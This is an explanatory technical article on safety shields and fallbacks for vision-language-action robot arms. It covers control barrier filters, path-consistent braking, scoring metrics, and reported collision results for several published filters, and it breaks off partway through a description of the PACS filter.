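# Safety shields and fallbacks for vision-language-action robots: correcting, halting, logging and escalating unsafe actions

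## How a vision-language-action robot acts and where a shield sits

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images, readings from the robot's joints and an instruction in ordinary language into robot motion. Engineers train most VLAs by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, usually by remote control, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. One network can then close a drawer or put a sponge in a basket without a separate controller for each job. Two widely used models are π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, and GR00T, from Nvidia.

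This training does not guarantee safe motion. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, fine-tuned both models on demonstrations in which obstacles stood on the table but never in the way. When they then placed an obstacle on the direct path to the goal, both models hit it in every trial, on two tasks with 20 trials each.

A shield, or safety filter, is a separate component between the network and the motors. It checks each proposed action and passes, changes or rejects it. When no acceptable action is left, a fallback takes over, and the robot may brake, back away, hold its position or wait for a person.

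### From instruction to motor

In one of the two tasks in the experiment above, the robot is instructed to put a sponge into a basket. It receives images from one camera on its wrist and another beside the arm, along with its joint angles. A vision-language backbone, a network pretrained on images and text, encodes the images and the instruction. A second network, the action expert, turns that encoding into movement. In π0.5 and GR00T N1, the action expert starts from random noise and refines it over several passes into a smooth sequence of actions. OpenVLA, an earlier open model, generates actions as discrete tokens one after another, much as a language model generates words.

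In this experiment, each action is a small displacement of the gripper and a width for its fingers. The network predicts a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, in one call. According to *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026), the idea became popular through a 2023 imitation-learning method named Action Chunking with Transformers. The robot usually executes only the first part of a chunk before it switches to a new one. In an example from *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), each chunk contains ten actions of 50 milliseconds each, or half a second of motion. The robot executes the first five, which takes a quarter of a second, and then a chunk computed from a newer image replaces the rest. Executing fewer actions per chunk lets the robot react sooner, but it takes more network calls and produces more joins between independently generated chunks.

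Each model call takes time, during which the arm either holds still (synchronous execution) or keeps moving on the old chunk (asynchronous execution). Suppose a call takes 100 milliseconds, or $L = 2$ steps, and the robot executes $H = 5$ actions per chunk. In synchronous mode, the robot executes each action an average of $(H-1)/2 + L = 4$ steps, or 200 milliseconds, after capturing the image it is based on. An object moving at 0.1 metres per second travels two centimetres in that time. At this object speed and latency, Wen and colleagues saw success fall from 71.5 to 40.5 percent on one task and from 86.5 to 74.0 percent on another. So a VLA is a poor final safeguard against a hand that enters the scene between two images, and a shield using the same old image would be no better.

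A fast low-level controller runs below the VLA and makes the joints track each command. In the sponge experiment, the VLA ran at 15 hertz and the controller at 1,000 hertz, so the controller completed about 67 cycles for each VLA cycle. Other set-ups are similar. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies joint commands at 15 hertz in simulation, and *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses a control rate of 20 hertz. The controller has no information about the sponge, the basket or anything between them, so it tracks a dangerous command as accurately as a safe one.

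### What the shield does to an action

The shield sits between the VLA's output and this controller. In its simplest form it is a function

$$a_{\text{exec}} = S(s, a_{\text{nom}})$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a_{\text{nom}}$ is the nominal action that the policy proposes, and $a_{\text{exec}}$ is the action that the controller receives. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, add the list of constraints as a third input. They tested the arrangement on a real air-hockey robot. Their policy, a fine-tuned version of the open model Octo, outputs gripper velocities across the table. A standard geometric calculation converts these into joint velocities, the safety layer alters them where necessary, and the joint controller gets the result. Without the layer the robot broke its constraints heavily, although the training demonstrations were safe. With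 it the robot kept to them and also scored more goals. Air hockey is a kind case, however, because the engineers know exactly where the table is.

On a cluttered kitchen counter, the shield must estimate $s$. Joint sensors give the arm's position, but cameras must locate obstacles. Huang and colleagues run an object detector on the colour image, use depth readings to locate the object in space, and fit one ellipsoid around it and another around the gripper. The shield then keeps the two ellipsoids apart. If the detector misses an obstacle, the shield cannot steer the gripper away from it. *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the conditions for a working filter, along with a fallback for when the filter's own optimisation fails.

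Now suppose a glass stands between the arm and the basket, and the gripper must stay at least 5 centimetres from it. The safe set is every state in which $h(x) \geq 0$, where $h(x)$ is the gripper's distance from the glass minus 5 centimetres. The policy proposes moving the gripper 2 centimetres straight towards the glass.

- Pass: the gripper is 20 centimetres away. The move leaves 18, and the shield sends it on unchanged.
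- Clip: the gripper is 6 centimetres away. The move would leave 4, so the shield shortens it to 1 centimetre.
- Replace: the gripper is at the limit of 5 centimetres. Clipping would leave no motion at all, and the arm would stand in front of the glass for as long as the policy repeated its proposal. The shield sends a different action, such as a short lift.
- Reject: the forearm now blocks the camera's view of the glass. The shield cannot verify any action, so it sends none, and the fallback takes over.

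Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give formal versions of the two middle cases. Let $\varphi(s,a) = 1$ mean that a verifier has confirmed action $a$ as safe in state $s$. Clipping is then a projection: the shield looks for the verified action closest to the nominal one,

$$\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \text{dist}(a_{\text{nom}}, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat a) = 1.$$

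Replacement does not require the substitute to be close to the action the robot proposed. The substitute may be a random draw from the verified actions or the output of a failsafe controller. When there is too little time to compute the whole set of safe actions, the failsafe controller is the only practical choice. The verifier may reject a safe action, but it never approves an unsafe one. This holds only if its model covers everything the real robot and its surroundings can do. In benchmarks on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, replacement did best on average despite its simplicity. But those agents had learned with the safety method in place, so the ranking may not apply to a VLA trained without a shield.

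Halting, logging and escalation add to what the function $S$ does. A halt is one possible fallback, but it ends the danger only where standing still is safe. A log of the state, the nominal action and the executed action lets an engineer work out later whether the policy or the shield made the task fail, though it protects nobody at the moment of an intervention. Escalation passes the decision to a person or a slower planning system with knowledge that the shield lacks. A person can, for example, move the glass. Among the systems listed in *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), Safety Chip blocks actions that violate rules about the order of events and prompts the model again, while RoboSafe blocks an action or requests a new plan.

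### How researchers score a shielded robot

An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. The task success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task. The collision rate here is the share in which it touches something it should not, but papers define this term differently. *Your Model Already Knows* counts an episode once if the robot contacts any obstacle other than its target. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) divides the number of collisions in each episode by its number of timesteps and averages the result. One collision in a 200-step episode counts as 1 under the first definition and 0.005 under the second, so a robot that takes more timesteps gets a better score under the second definition even if it has the same number of collisions.

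The safe success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task and breaks no safety constraint. Luo and colleagues write it as

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(1 - V_i)$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ reached the goal and $V_i$ is 1 if it contained a violation. Replacing $(1 - V_i)$ with $V_i$ gives the unsafe success rate, and the two add up to the ordinary success rate. The intervention rate, finally, is the share of steps at which the shield does not pass the nominal action unchanged.

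The following counts are invented. Each column covers 20 episodes of 200 steps.

| | No shield | Moderate shield | Shield that rejects almost everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Episodes with a collision | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Completed without a collision | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| Steps changed or rejected, of 4,000 | none | 480 | 3,800 |

Success alone favours the robot with no shield, at 70 percent against 55. Collision rate alone favours the robot that never does anything. Only safe success puts the moderate shield in front, at 55 percent against 40, and its intervention rate of 12 percent gives a sense of how often it had to act. (A lead of three episodes in 20 could easily be luck, which is worth remembering because many experiments on real robots are about this size.)

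Both mistakes also occur with real results. The unshielded policies of Huang and colleagues had a safe success rate of zero throughout, but their completion rates of 30 to 70 percent, depending on model and task, would look respectable alone. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite error in its own original acceptance test, which did not count completions. The shield cut violations by 98 to 100 percent on five simulated tasks and by 34.9 percent on a sixth, but task success was zero on all six. The shield enforced a forbidden zone across the middle of the workspace, which made it discard the policy's entire action on 75 to 100 percent of steps.

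A high intervention rate does not by itself show that the shield is at fault. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested two learned filters that work from camera images on a block-stacking task. Their intervention rates were about 72 and 69 percent, and the task success rates were 2 and 0 percent. Determining whether a filter caused the failures or the policy could not do the task anyway requires a comparison with the unshielded policy.

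Safe success also depends on which constraints someone has written down. In one SafeStage task, the robot must move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. If the policy moves the can right away, the bottle falls, but a conventional goal check still records a success. Counting the robot's collisions could also miss the fall, since the robot is supposed to touch the can.

### Two older ideas behind the shield

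Engineers were guarding complicated controllers with simple ones decades before VLAs existed. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an early version of the Simplex architecture, which was meant to let factories replace control software without shutting down the plant. It divides the plant's states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. A trusted safety unit sits between the new software and the rest of the system. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members rewrote the controller and planted bugs in it. The developers reported that these changes could improve control but not degrade it.

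Under the rule in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), the system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts any other. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which flies on sophisticated new control software but keeps a secondary controller based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

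This approach is attractive for VLAs because no one can specify the correct joint motion for putting a sponge into a basket. It only requires deciding whether the simple controller could recover from a command's result, not whether the command is correct. But a robot arm among loose household objects has no obvious counterpart to the 747's control laws.

The word "shield" comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. An engineer supplies a coarse model of the environment and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds every state from which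 the agent can keep the rule whatever happens next. In the paper's example, a water tank holds 100 litres, water can flow in at up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses an action and offers it only safe ones. A post-posed shield acts after the choice and corrects the action only if it is unsafe. Post-posed shields work on a policy that has finished learning and contains no information about the shield, so they are the natural fit for a pretrained VLA.

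Adding a shield after training is convenient, but *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents performed better when they trained with the shield in place, because they learned a good strategy within its limits. Agents that receive a shield only after training, as most VLAs do, may already have learned a strategy that the shield keeps overriding.

Current proposals for VLA robots take four main approaches to safety. Control barrier filters solve a small optimisation problem at each step and change the policy's proposed action as little as the constraint allows. Braking methods slow or stop the robot along the policy's planned path, and related methods limit its speed and energy so that any contact does little harm. Learned judges predict the outcome of an action, so they can cover hazards, such as a spill, that are hard to express as a distance. Constrained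 training builds the safety requirement into the policy so that it proposes fewer unsafe actions.

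## Control barrier filters that change the action as little as possible

A control barrier filter corrects a policy's actions without changing the policy itself. It passes every action that satisfies the safety constraint and replaces any action that would violate it with the nearest one that would not. A VLA has to learn from demonstrations how to put a sponge into a basket, but supporters of barrier filters see no reason to make it learn a rule as easy to write down as "stay 5 centimetres away from the glass".

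Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *VLSA* that retraining takes a lot of computation and safe real-world data, and usually turns safety into a penalty in the reward, which a policy may incur to finish the task. A filter enforces the constraint as a hard limit and works with a model that someone else has already trained. Agarwal (2026) adds in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* that fine-tuning on collision-free demonstrations requires demonstrations that contain the hazard, whereas an engineer can add a new hazard to a filter while the robot is running.

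### The barrier condition

The method is older than VLAs. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed it with cars in mind. Let $x$ be the robot's state and $u$ the command. The filter needs a model of how the command moves the robot, usually of the form

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

where $f$ describes how the state changes without any command and $g$ describes what the command adds. For a gripper whose command sets its velocity directly, $f$ is zero.

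In the example of the glass, the safe set was $h(x) \geq 0$, with $h$ the gripper's distance from the glass minus 5 centimetres. A filter could permit any motion until $h$ reaches zero and only then forbid a closer approach, but a gripper arriving at full speed would have to stop dead. The barrier condition slows the gripper earlier by limiting how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h = \nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \;\geq\; -\alpha\, h(x)$$

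Here $\nabla h$ is the gradient, which points in the direction of fastest increase in $h$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number the engineer chooses. The permitted approach speed is proportional to $h$, so the gripper can approach quickly when it is far from the glass but may not come any closer at $h = 0$. The general definition, as in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), allows any continuous, strictly increasing function of $h$ that equals zero at $h = 0$, but the linear version is a common choice.

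If the condition holds at every moment, then

$$h(x(t)) \;\geq\; h(x(0))\, e^{-\alpha t}$$

and the right-hand side never falls below zero if it starts at or above it. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, a property that control theorists call forward invariance. The condition also helps a robot that starts slightly outside. In that case $h$ is negative, the right-hand side of the barrier condition is positive, and $h$ has to rise.

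For $h$ to be a control barrier function, at least one command must satisfy the condition in every state. A gripper that can stop instantly always has such a command, because at zero speed its distance from a stationary glass does not change. A real arm has momentum and cannot stop instantly, so it may have no such command in some states. Filters for VLAs generally ignore momentum. They limit the commanded velocity and rely on the fast low-level controller to track it, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the controller does this.

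### The nearest permitted action

At each step the filter solves

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \geq -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the nominal action. This is a quadratic program: the quantity to minimise is quadratic in $u$ and the constraint is linear in it. Computers solve such programs quickly and reliably. Geometrically, the constraint cuts the space of commands in two with a flat boundary. If the nominal action lies on the permitted side, the solver returns it unchanged. Otherwise the solver returns the closest point on the boundary. With one constraint there is even a formula. Write $a = g^\top \nabla h$ and $b = -\alpha h - \nabla h^\top f$, so that the constraint reads $a^\top u \geq b$. Then

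$$u^* = u_{\text{nom}} + \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{b - a^\top u_{\text{nom}}}{\|a\|^2}\right) a$$

The settings of AEGIS, the filter that Hu and colleagues built, give a convenient numerical example. In their model the gripper moves at $0.2u$ metres per second, and $\alpha$ is 10. Suppose $h$ is simply the distance to the obstacle in metres, and the policy commands full speed, $u = 1$, straight at it. Then $\dot h = -0.2u$, and the barrier condition becomes $-0.2u \geq -10h$, or

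$$u \leq 50h$$

| Distance to obstacle | Largest permitted $u$ | Executed $u$ | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 1.5 | 1 | 20 cm/s |
| 2 cm | 1 | 1 | 20 cm/s |
| 1 cm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 cm/s |
| 0.5 cm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 cm/s |

The filter allows full speed at 3 centimetres, begins to act at 2 centimetres, and halves the speed at 1 centimetre. Once it begins to act, the remaining distance halves about every 0.07 seconds but never reaches zero.

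Suppose the policy now aims partly past the obstacle, with a component of 0.8 towards it and 0.6 upwards. At 1 centimetre, the filter cuts the 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves the 0.6 alone, so the gripper starts to slide up and over. The filter minimises the change to each command, which may not be the change that disturbs the task least. If the policy aims straight at the obstacle, the command has no sideways part to preserve, and the gripper slows to a standstill in front of it. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with limit cycles, in which a filtered system repeats the same loop forever.

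### When the robot holds each command

The proof above assumes that the command changes continuously, but a real robot holds each command for a fraction of a second before computing the next. Suppose it holds each one for 0.2 seconds. When the gripper is 3 centimetres from the obstacle, the filter still allows full speed, but the gripper then travels 4 centimetres and ends up 1 centimetre inside the obstacle. When it starts 1 centimetre away, the filter allows half speed, and the gripper travels 2 centimetres and again ends up 1 centimetre inside. Both commands satisfied the barrier condition when the filter checked them.

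Within 2 centimetres of the obstacle, holding an action for $T$ seconds multiplies the distance by $1 - 10T$. AEGIS runs at 20 hertz, so $T$ is 0.05 seconds and the distance safely halves with each step. At $T = 0.1$ the gripper reaches the surface, and any longer hold puts it inside the obstacle. The threshold in this example is $1/\alpha$, so an engineer who raises $\alpha$ to let the gripper approach the obstacle faster also needs to run the filter more often.

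*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) states that meeting the condition only at the sampling moments does not guarantee safety, and tightens the condition by a margin that bounds the error between updates. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead compares $h$ at the start and the predicted end of the hold, with a margin that grows with the length of the hold, and proves safety at all times in between. In the example, an engineer could require that at least half the distance remain after 0.2 seconds. At 3 centimetres this limits $u$ to 0.375, and the gripper stops 1.5 centimetres short. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a looser guarantee that the robot stays within a slightly enlarged version of the safe set if the error from holding is small enough. An engineer who can bound the enlargement could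 add it to the 5 centimetres around the glass in advance.

### How AEGIS finds the obstacle

The filter needs $h$, but a VLA receives only images, so AEGIS has to derive an obstacle's shape and position from an image. It first gives a vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, the instruction and an image of the scene. AEGIS prompts the model to name the single most critical obstacle by colour and type, such as "red milk carton", preferably from a predefined list.

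An object detector, GroundingDINO, then searches the image for a red milk carton, and AEGIS keeps only the bounding box with the highest confidence. AEGIS uses depth readings from two viewpoints to turn the pixels inside that box into a 3D point cloud. It removes points outside the workspace, discards the 20 percent farthest from the centre of the cloud, and keeps the largest remaining cluster. It then fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses this cluster. A second ellipsoid of fixed size encloses the gripper.

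The distance between two ellipsoids has no simple formula, so AEGIS places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and takes $h$ to be the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If $h$ is positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids and they cannot be touching. The program also turns the plane a little at each step to keep this distance as large as possible, since a badly angled plane would rule out safe motions. The quadratic program runs after all the perception is done and takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, about 2 percent of the control cycle.

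Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they built for the purpose. It extends LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks in which the arm rarely hits anything. They added everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tasks, placing them near the target object at Level I and directly in the path of motion at Level II. Each of the resulting 32 scenes has 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The project page of *VLSA* reports that π0.5 avoided collisions in 18.69 percent of episodes without AEGIS and 77.85 percent with it. Task success also rose, because the arm knocked fewer objects into its path.

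In those runs the gripper could move but not rotate. When Hu and colleagues also allowed rotation, avoidance rose from 17.1 to 68.9 percent. Other researchers have since obtained similar results with the same code. Agarwal measured 69.25 percent using a different vision-language model to name the obstacle. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, measured 73.0 percent. They supplied the correct obstacle names from the simulator, ran the filter at 100 hertz and counted collisions somewhat differently. The improvement is therefore real, but with full gripper motion AEGIS still collides in roughly three episodes out of ten. Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a physical arm, on two tasks with two levels each. They report that it avoided obstacles that the policy alone hit, but give no counts.

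### What the AEGIS theorem covers

AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the vision-language model has named the right object and the detector has found it. It also assumes that the two ellipsoids completely enclose the real obstacle and the real gripper, that the gripper starts in a safe position, and that the program enforces the barrier condition throughout. The proof covers only the gripper and one obstacle, not the forearm or anything else on the table.

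AEGIS fits an ellipsoid around the nearest 80 percent of the points, which makes these assumptions hard to meet. The ellipsoid may not enclose the other 20 percent, which may be stray readings but may also be part of the obstacle, such as the spout of a teapot. Hu and colleagues list this as one cause of the remaining collisions, along with naming the wrong obstacle, locating it inaccurately, and hitting it with an unguarded part of the arm. They attribute all of these except the last to perception rather than the control logic.

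Later experiments suggest that perception is only part of the explanation. Agarwal gave a filter the hazard's exact geometry and motion from the simulator. The robot still collided in 21.94 percent of episodes when the filter guarded only the gripper, and in 14.44 percent when it also guarded the wrist and forearm. Wilkinson and colleagues found that the object a robot is holding, which AEGIS does not model, also accounts for many collisions. In their own whole-arm filter, adding the held object to the protected shape cut collisions from 23.3 to 8.8 percent of episodes.

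### Updating the obstacles at every step

AEGIS locates its obstacle only once, at the start of the episode. If someone then moves the milk carton, the filter steers the gripper around the carton's old position and doesn't stop it from hitting the carton at its new one. Running the whole perception pipeline at each step would fix this, but the pipeline's vision-language model is far too slow. *Your Model Already Knows* describes KNOWS, a filter that works without that vision-language model.

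KNOWS identifies the one object the robot is reaching for, rather than the dangerous object, and treats everything else as an obstacle. It finds the target using attention heads in the policy's own network, which compute how strongly one part of the network's input should influence the processing of another. VLAs such as π0.5 contain many of these heads, and in π0.5 a few put most of their weight on the image region containing the object the arm is approaching. The developers recorded all the heads during four episodes and picked the one that did this best.

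During a task, KNOWS adds up the attention that falls on each object over the most recent images and divides by the object's area, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. It exempts the object with the highest score from the filter, unless the second-highest score is too close. In that case, it exempts nothing and the arm has to avoid everything in the scene. A fast segmentation network tracks every object from image to image. KNOWS fits each ellipsoid once and then updates only its centre.

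This takes 49.3 milliseconds per step on average, just under the 50 milliseconds available at a control rate of 20 hertz. Segmentation takes 19.3 milliseconds and the quadratic program, which now has one constraint per obstacle, takes 11.4. Reading the attention adds only 0.8. An average so close to the limit suggests that some steps exceed it, even on the workstation used for the measurement, which has two powerful graphics processors, one of them running the policy.

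The developers added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle moves into the robot's way over 1.5 seconds. They compared KNOWS with a fixed filter, which gets the correct obstacle from the simulator at the start and never updates it. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the robot collided in 76 percent of episodes with no filter, 71 percent with the fixed filter and 27 percent with KNOWS. A filter with a perfect but outdated estimate was therefore hardly better than none. On the two original levels, where nothing moves by itself, the fixed filter did better, with collisions in 21 percent of episodes, compared with 27 percent for KNOWS. Most of this difference comes from the long tasks with several stages. It arises partly because KNOWS works from images, as a real robot must, without the simulator's ground truth.

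KNOWS applies the barrier condition from one step to the next, as $h_{t+1} \geq (1-\gamma)h_t$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which avoids the simplest kind of overshoot. But the paper describes $h$ as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate. The filter guards only the gripper, and the paper reports occasional collisions involving the elbow and upper arm.

### Guarding the forearm and following a moving hazard

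Agarwal's shield keeps much of the AEGIS pipeline, including the single named hazard, but protects more of the robot. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, with three overlapping along the forearm. Each adds a constraint to the same quadratic program, so a command must satisfy all five constraints.

The policy commands only the gripper, so the program must predict how each command will move the forearm. The simulated arm has seven joints, but a gripper's position and orientation have only six dimensions, so many combinations of joint motion produce the same gripper motion. The program bases its prediction on the smallest one, but the arm's controller may use another, and then the forearm does not move quite as predicted. In the static scenes of SafeLIBERO, guarding the extra links reduced collisions from 31.31 to 25.19 percent.

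To follow a moving hazard, the shield uses optical flow, which tracks small patches of an image from one frame to the next. Every fifth control step, or four times a second, it measures how far the patches on the hazard have shifted and moves the ellipsoid by the same amount. The ellipsoid keeps its original size and orientation, and the method assumes that the hazard stays at the same height. Optical flow takes much less computation than the segmentation in KNOWS. On a laptop processor, an optical-flow update takes about 3 milliseconds and solving the barrier program takes about 2.

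Agarwal tested six conditions with 624 episodes each. In one the hazard stood still, and in the others it circled, shuttled back and forth or moved away at 5 centimetres per second. Averaged over all six, the shield reduced collisions from 65.62 to 27.27 percent of episodes, compared with 35.74 percent for AEGIS. These figures count an episode as a collision if the hazard shifts by more than a millimetre, whether or not the robot touched it. When only recorded contact between robot and hazard is counted, the shield reduced collisions from 53.85 to 13.17 percent.

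The shield also worked on a small physical arm, an SO-101, in four placement tasks with four episodes each. The arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 episodes without the shield and in 3 of 16 with it. If the shield made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in only about one in 90 experiments. But a person carried the hazard by hand, perhaps not the same way every time. Agarwal does not claim statistical significance for these counts.

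Agarwal states that the barrier conditions preserve the safe set if the hazard stands still, the filter has the exact state and geometry, the robot starts safely, commands change continuously under the modelled dynamics, and the program always has a solution. The working shield meets few of these conditions. It estimates the geometry from images, holds each command for a step and moves the ellipsoid only every quarter of a second, during which a hazard at 5 centimetres per second covers 1.25 centimetres. When the program has no solution, the current version executes the policy's original action, whereas KNOWS would stop the arm. Even when there is a solution, the action satisfies the barrier condition only for the latest estimate of the hazard's position, so the drop in collisions is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

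### How much perception errors cost

In the condition where the hazard moves 30 centimetres and stops, Agarwal replaced parts of the perception system with perfect information from the simulator, one at a time:

| What the filter uses | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% |
| Hazard position from the start of the episode | 30.29% |
| Detected shape, position from optical flow | 22.44% |
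| Detected shape, true motion | 20.19% |
| Exact shape, true motion | 18.43% |

Perfect perception would thus remove only 4 of the remaining 22 percentage points. Letting the position estimate go stale worsens the result by about twice as much. But collisions hardly changed whether the shield updated the position at every step or once per second, and began to rise only when it waited two seconds or more.

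The filter still works well when the fitted ellipsoid is slightly out of place. On static scenes, the ellipsoid's centre was typically off by 2 centimetres. When Agarwal displaced the ellipsoid by 2.5 centimetres, the filter kept 92 percent of its benefit, and at 5 centimetres it kept 73 percent. But when the hazard moved 5 centimetres and the ellipsoid did not, the filter kept only 28 percent.

Detecting the hazard again during the episode did no better than never updating the initial detection. To avoid switching to the wrong object, the system accepted a new detection only if it was within 5 centimetres of the last position, so it rejected correct detections of a hazard that had moved further. When the hazard was stationary, repeated detection raised collisions by almost 9 points because the estimated shape kept changing.

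Naming errors were rare, and the collision rate was the same with names from the vision-language model as with corrected ones. But in 6 of the 624 episodes, the model produced the same plausible but wrong phrase, and the filter guarded the wrong object. A barrier filter gives no sign of this kind of failure, because its optimization problem still has a solution and $h$ stays positive even though $h$ is computed for the wrong object.

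### Protecting the whole arm

VLPSA, the filter of Wilkinson and colleagues, does not name a hazard at all. Depth sensors build a three-dimensional map of which parts of the workspace contain something. From this map the system computes $h$ everywhere at once by solving Poisson's equation,

$$\nabla^2 h = f \quad \text{with } f < 0 \text{ in free space and } h = 0 \text{ on every surface}$$

The $f$ here is unrelated to the one in the motion model. The same equation gives the temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls and furniture stay at zero degrees. The solution is positive in open space and falls smoothly to zero at every surface, however irregular, so the system does not need ellipsoids. The filter imposes the barrier condition at several hundred points spread over the arm and any object it holds. On the physical robot, it recomputes $h$ 40 times per second and filters commands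 150 times per second.

On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA avoided collisions in 91.2 percent of episodes, compared with 73.0 percent for AEGIS and 23.1 percent for the policy alone, but AEGIS completed more tasks. Wilkinson and colleagues show a physical Franka arm moving a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly enter its workspace, with $h$ staying positive throughout. They present these as demonstrations and don't give the number of trials.

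The accompanying proof covers the whole surface of the arm and the held object, as long as the map never understates an obstacle, the object does not slip in the grip, and the arm tracks its commanded velocities. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to failures of these conditions: obstacles that no sensor observed, objects that slipped, and a simulation artefact that disturbed the tracking. Obstacles also must not move too fast, because the map would lag behind them and the arm might be too slow to avoid them.

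### Corrections that the policy does not expect

A VLA plans a chunk of actions at a time. If a filter changes the third action, the policy doesn't adjust the fourth, which it planned from a position the arm never reached. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) concludes that filtering each action separately is poorly suited to VLAs and applies the barrier condition to the whole chunk at once. In a demonstration on a real robot, the arm went around a fragile bottle and completed its task. VLPSA treats the chunk as a continuous path, which the filter follows as closely as safety allows, so the arm returns to the policy's plan after avoiding an obstacle.

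Neither method changes how the policy responds to the next image. Hu and colleagues noticed that AEGIS sometimes lifted the gripper over an obstacle to a height rarely seen in the training data, where the policy behaved erratically and did not return to the goal. *Intervention-Robust VLA* describes the same distribution shift. According to the paper, a robot that only brakes along its planned path is less affected, but it cannot get around an obstacle that blocks the path.

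## Braking on the planned path and limiting speed and energy

Path-consistent braking lets a shield control how fast the robot moves along the policy's planned path, but not where the path goes. The arm may slow down or stop, but the shield never steers it into unfamiliar positions, which the policy may handle badly. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, point out that people record demonstrations without a safety filter running, so a policy has little chance to learn how to continue after a filter makes the robot swerve.

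Their second argument is that a barrier filter's optimization problem may have no solution when no safe action seems to be left, whereas a braking shield still has a complete stop that it checked in advance.

### A stop that is always ready

Nobody can predict exactly how a person near the robot will move, but there are limits to how fast people move. The shield uses these limits to compute a reachable set, which contains every state the person could be in at time $t$:

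$$\mathcal{R}(t) = \{\chi(t;\, x_0,\, u(\cdot)) \;\mid\; x_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0,\ u(\tau) \in \mathcal{U} \text{ for all } \tau\}$$

Here $\chi$ is the trajectory that starts at $x_0$ and follows the motion $u(\cdot)$. The set $\mathcal{X}_0$ contains every starting state that fits the sensor reading, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains every motion the person can make. Suppose the sensors locate a hand to within 1 centimetre and the hand moves at no more than 1.6 metres per second. After 0.1 seconds the hand is within 17 centimetres of the measured point, and after 0.3 seconds it is within 49 centimetres.

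The robot also has a reachable set, which is much smaller because the shield has the planned motion and only needs to allow for tracking errors. If the space the hand could occupy does not overlap with the space the arm could occupy, contact is impossible.

The hand's set grows so quickly that no shield could verify a whole task this way. The shield instead verifies a very short piece of the planned motion, followed by a braking manoeuvre along the same path, called the fail-safe trajectory. If both pass, the robot executes the piece; otherwise, it executes the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

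We can prove by induction that the robot always has a verified stop. It starts at rest in a safe position, where it can stay. Suppose that at some later moment it has a verified stop. If the next piece passes the check, the robot executes it and ends with a new verified stop. If the piece fails, the robot still has the old stop, which remains valid because its reachable sets already covered everything the person could have done in the meantime.

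This proof does not depend on the policy. A policy that produced random motions would make the robot stop constantly, but it could not make the robot unsafe. The proof assumes correct bounds on the sensor error, the person's speed and the arm's tracking error. It also treats a stationary robot as safe, even if someone walks into it.

### From an action chunk to a thousand checks per second

Earlier filters of this type accepted one target position at a time and planned for the robot to stop there. With a policy that outputs chunks of actions, the robot would have to stop after every action or skip some and lose fine detail. PACS, Römer and colleagues' path-consistent safety filter, plans through a series of actions at once. They designed it for diffusion policies, which refine noise into chunks as π0.5 does, and for VLAs that generate actions this way.

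On their physical robot it works as follows:

1. The policy outputs a chunk of 16 changes in joint angles, or 50 in the case of SmolVLA, a small open VLA.
2. PACS adds the first six changes to the current joint angles, one after another, to get a list of waypoints.
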